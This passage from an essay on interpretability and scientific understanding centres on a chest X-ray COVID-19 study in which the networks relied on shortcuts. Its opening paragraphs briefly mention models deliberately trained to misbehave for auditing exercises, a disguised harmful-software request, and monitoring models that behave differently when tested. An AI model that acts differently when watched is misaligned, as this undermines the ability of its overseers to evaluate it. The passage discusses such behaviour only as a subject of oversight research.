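Researchers also need cases where they already know the right answer. They can train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask investigators who don't know about it to find the fault. AI agents using the autoencoders did better at this than agents using other methods. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the texts helped the investigation as a whole, which can succeed despite some false leads. The faults were also ones that somebody had thought of. The experience of Friedman and colleagues is a reason to ask how the tool performs on kinds of behaviour that its training did not cover.

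An attribution graph has an advantage over text here because its error nodes show where the replacement model has failed to account for something. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a disguised request for harmful software, almost all the points on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph was clearly not a full account of why the model refused. A paragraph of text doesn't show its gaps this way, so it would need to come with a measure of what it leaves out, such as the share of the activation that the second copy failed to recover.

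Monitoring requires less than explanation. If descriptions that mention a test reliably appear when a model behaves differently because it is being tested, a developer can use them as a warning, as a sailor uses a falling barometer. But to change the behaviour, the developer has to know what it depends on. Someone who believed Haiku's account of carrying would look for a step that passes the 1 to the tens column, but the tracing shows no such step.

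## Chest X-ray classifiers: whether explaining the model explains the disease

Researchers who trace how a language model adds want to learn about the model, but scientists often want to use a model to learn about something else. If a neural network can detect a disease in chest X-rays, for example, learning what it relies on might also reveal something about the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the illness from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), trained networks by the same methods and found that they relied largely on features of the images that had nothing to do with the disease.

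### What the networks relied on

DeGrave and his co-authors built two datasets from public collections of X-rays. They designed Dataset I to resemble the data used for the earlier networks. The table gives the numbers of X-rays and patients they report for each source.

| Dataset | COVID-19 | Source | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Figures in scientific papers and other web sources | 408 | 262 |
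| I | No | One hospital in the United States | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| II | Yes | Several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 1,596 | 1,015 |
| II | No | One hospital in Valencia | 96,270 | 63,939 |

In both datasets, the positive and negative images came from different collections, so any consistent difference between the collections also separates the patients with COVID-19 from the others. The Allen School (2021), the three researchers' computer science school, explains that a network can succeed by learning to recognise which collection an image came from, without learning anything about the disease.

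Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their performance on Dataset II, which stood in for new hospitals. (This presumably means half of their advantage over guessing, since guessing scores 50 per cent on the measure used.) The researchers had expected Dataset II to cause less trouble because its images came from a single region, but networks trained on it did just as badly on Dataset I. Simpler networks were no better. Some of the Spanish patients might have had COVID-19 without any visible sign of it, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

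To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the markers that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the collections.

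The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. In another test, the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

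These figures come from individual images, so they don't show how much the markers contributed overall. The networks could also have learned real signs of the disease. When the researchers trained another network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, it changed the markers and borders but also made the lungs hazier. The classifiers probably harmed few patients, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such networks was probably rare or nonexistent.

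### An explanation of a model of a disease

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use this study to argue that explaining a model is never enough to explain what it models. They describe a chain,

f ← h ← g,

where f is the real phenomenon, h is a model trained to approximate it, and g is an explanation that approximates the model. Researchers check whether the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens. They check whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares the way the model works with the way the phenomenon works, which Oh and Jin call its structure and which includes its causes and mechanisms.

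The saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied on markers, but they showed this in the same way as reliance on the lungs. Nothing in the maps distinguished the irrelevant feature from the relevant one. The researchers could tell them apart because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Testing at new hospitals exposed the reliance on markers, but Oh and Jin next consider a shortcut that works everywhere. Suppose that at every hospital the sick lie or stand differently from the healthy for their X-rays. A network that relies on damage to the lungs will then make the same predictions for every available patient as one that relies on the position of the shoulders, so no test on those patients can distinguish the two. Adding another hospital won't help unless the correlation breaks there.

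A patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy person would settle the matter. No such patient turns up naturally, so researchers would have to edit an image to create one, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about where the correlation fails.

This worry is partly justified. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in positioning in both of their datasets, and found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too. Some of the performance that remained at new hospitals may therefore also have come from shortcuts, so the researchers conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the original performance.

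Finally, Oh and Jin imagine two models that give the correct diagnosis for every possible image and use no shortcuts. In one, separate parts of the network might correspond to fluid, inflammation and other effects of the virus. The other might amount to a table that lists the correct diagnosis for each image. Someone could describe either model with perfect faithfulness, but only the description of the first would match the disease. A scientist who had the first model and believed its explanation would be right, but Oh and Jin say she would be right only by luck, because she would have had the same grounds for believing the explanation of the second.

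That seems too strict as a general rule, because evidence can support a belief without excluding every alternative. A network's success does rule out structures that would have led to wrong predictions. But it gives no reason to prefer any one of the remaining structures, and there may be very many. So Oh and Jin's conclusion holds for any claim about which of the remaining structures the disease has.

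X-ray networks are also limited because they work from effect to cause. The virus damages the lungs, and the damage affects the image, while the network starts with the image and arrives at a diagnosis. Even a complete account of how it does this would show how to recognise COVID-19 but not why anyone has it, just as we can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow without explaining the height. At most, the account could suggest something about the disease's effects, such as haze in a particular part of the lungs.

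### Building the structure in

One might try to avoid the problem by allowing only models that share the phenomenon's structure. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) discusses an example from astronomy. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on observations of the planets' orbits, then searched for a formula that reproduced what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

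The phrase understates the result a little, because the researchers had not told the network how the force depends on distance or what the planets' masses were. But they could interpret what it had learned as a force only because they had assumed that there were forces. Oh and Jin make the same point about causal assumptions in general. If researchers build a model that has to base its diagnosis on lung damage, it cannot use the shoulders instead, but only because of what they assumed. The parts of the model that the assumption leaves open, such as how it measures the damage, may still be unlike anything in the body.

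### Evidence for the link

Emily Sullivan was more hopeful in 2022. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a neural network, as with Schelling's model of segregation, is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, and that opacity matters much less. For example, a climate model may need to calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which a program can do in more than one way. A scientist can use the model to understand the weather without knowing which method the program uses.

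Sullivan compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One, which Andre Esteva and colleagues published in 2017, classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. Dermatologists already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so this network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. It is limited because its makers trained it mainly on images of white skin.

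The other network, by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that sexual orientation originates in exposure to hormones before birth. But many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and how people pose for a profile picture, and other research counts against the link they proposed. Sullivan concludes that this network gives no understanding of why people differ in sexual orientation, however well it predicts. The two networks are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain the difference between them.

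The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence for the link matters. But Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that it doesn't show opacity is irrelevant. Someone had to find out that the second network used grooming before we could object to it. The X-ray networks are an even clearer example. Radiologists knew what COVID-19 does to the lungs, much as dermatologists know about moles, but this knowledge didn't connect the networks with the disease, because the networks relied heavily on something else. A skin network could fail in the same way if doctors tended to place a ruler beside the moles that worried them.

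Sullivan can accept much of this. She requires a rough idea of how a model works before we can learn from it, and thinks that saliency maps can provide enough of one to expose a reliance on irrelevant features. Räz and Beisbart are less confident in the maps. Each map describes how a network responds to small changes in one image, and some methods produce much the same map even after someone has scrambled the network. As well as using maps, DeGrave and his co-authors swapped the markers, which required no detailed knowledge of the network's millions of connections. Their study therefore supports Sullivan's claim that we don't need to follow the whole computation, but it also shows that we need to know what the output depends on.

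### Learning from a model unlike its target

In 2024 Sullivan considered another objection, that we cannot learn about the world from neural networks because they are not similar to it. A skin network receives small, resized pictures as arrays of numbers and finds patterns in them by methods that have no counterpart in the skin. It may not represent moles, according to the similarity accounts that philosophers have applied to Schelling's board.

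Sullivan answers with a different account of representation, from the philosopher James Nguyen, in which a model represents something if there is a key for translating facts about the model into claims about its target. A photograph of Barack Obama with the colours inverted looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn just as much from it. For a neural network, an explanation method first identifies the features the network relies on, and the key then turns this into a claim about the world, for example that a certain pigmentation may be a sign of melanoma. Sullivan adds that someone who rejects Nguyen's account can instead treat networks as highly idealised models, which can help us understand possibilities even if they do not represent anything.

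This is a convincing reply to the demand for similarity. But we have the key to the inverted photograph because we know how it was made, and we usually lack the key for a network. Sullivan acknowledges that it may be unknown. What we learn also depends on which key we choose. For example, a certain style of marker raises an X-ray network's output, which can be translated into a true claim about which collection the image came from or a false claim about COVID-19. Oh and Jin note that a model without similarity to its target helps us understand it through such keys or through well-confirmed theory, and that the model's reliability supplies neither.

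### How much understanding a network provides

Räz and Beisbart think that whether Sullivan's optimism is justified depends on what "understanding" means. If it means grasping some connections within a subject, we can gain it from a network that we barely understand, but this is a rather weak claim. If it means understanding why something happens, they argue that our poor understanding of networks does limit us.

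Beisbart later worked out what understanding why would require, in terms that most theories of explanation could accept:

- The person has an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the fact in question and contains, for example, a law, a cause or a mechanism.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The person accepts the explanation and has good reason to.
- The person can use it to draw further conclusions, such as what would happen if things were slightly different.

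Suppose a network classifies a patient as having COVID-19. Its user could argue that the image has certain pixel values, that the diagnosis depends on pixel values in the way the network calculates, and that the patient therefore has COVID-19. Both premises may be true, but the user cannot tell whether a cause or mechanism is hidden in the calculation, and so doesn't know whether the argument is an explanation. The user might trust that the network contains an explanation, but Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself.

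He allows that if a network succeeded across an extremely broad range of cases, it would probably have to be sensitive to real laws or causes. But he thinks the networks of the time were too specialised to support this inference, and a network that only classifies chest X-rays surely is.

Beisbart also argues that reducing link uncertainty would not solve the problem, because we could have strong evidence that a network accurately tracks correlations in the world and still not know whether it contains an explanation. Sullivan's account of Schelling's model gives her a good answer. It requires evidence that connects the causes or dependencies the model uncovers with those at work in the world, so evidence of correlation alone would leave the link uncertain. But we can't look for evidence about the dependencies a network has uncovered until we know what they are. So Sullivan and Beisbart disagree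 mainly about how much we have to find out about the network, and both accept that networks can suggest causes for scientists to investigate.

Beisbart describes how this can work when researchers run a model several times. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger studied a machine-learning model of the earth's surface temperature. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases. This suggests that human activity is a cause of the warming, but only if the model tracks the connection correctly and no other cause changes along with the input. For example, a medical model might predict more infections among the elderly because more of them live in care homes. If the data don't record where people live, changing a patient's age in the model will seem to show that age itself affects the risk of infection.

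### From a possible sign to an actual one

If a faithful explanation shows that an X-ray network relies on haze near the outer edges of the lungs, we have a how-possibly explanation of why these patients' X-rays look as they do, namely that COVID-19 causes haze there. Oh and Jin would say that even this depends on outside knowledge, since without it we would have no more reason to take the haze seriously than to take the markers seriously.

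To turn it into a how-actually explanation, researchers could begin by X-raying everyone who arrives at a hospital with a cough, using the same machine and position, before anyone knows their test results. If the haze is still associated with a positive test, differences between collections or in positioning cannot explain this. Räz holds that we should treat what a network reveals as explanatory only where the network doesn't rely on such spurious features. But another infection that often accompanies COVID-19 could still be causing the haze. Researchers would therefore also have to compare COVID-19 patients with people who have other lung infections, and X-ray the same people repeatedly to see whether the haze appears after infection and fades as they recover.

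The most direct evidence would come from intervening on the disease. If a drug that stops the virus from multiplying also prevents the haze in a randomised trial, the haze depends on the virus. Tissue samples could show what the haze consists of and how the virus produces it. Adding haze to an X-ray image and running the network again cannot replace these studies, because it tests what the network's output depends on, not what causes haze in the lungs.

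If all these studies succeeded, the explanation of the haze would mention the virus and the inflamed tissue, and it would be just as good if the network had never existed. Sullivan thinks a well-supported model can still help doctors explain a patient's risks, but leaves open whether models are only temporary tools. In this example, the network's role would have been to suggest where to look, as Maxwell's spinning cells did for the displacement current.
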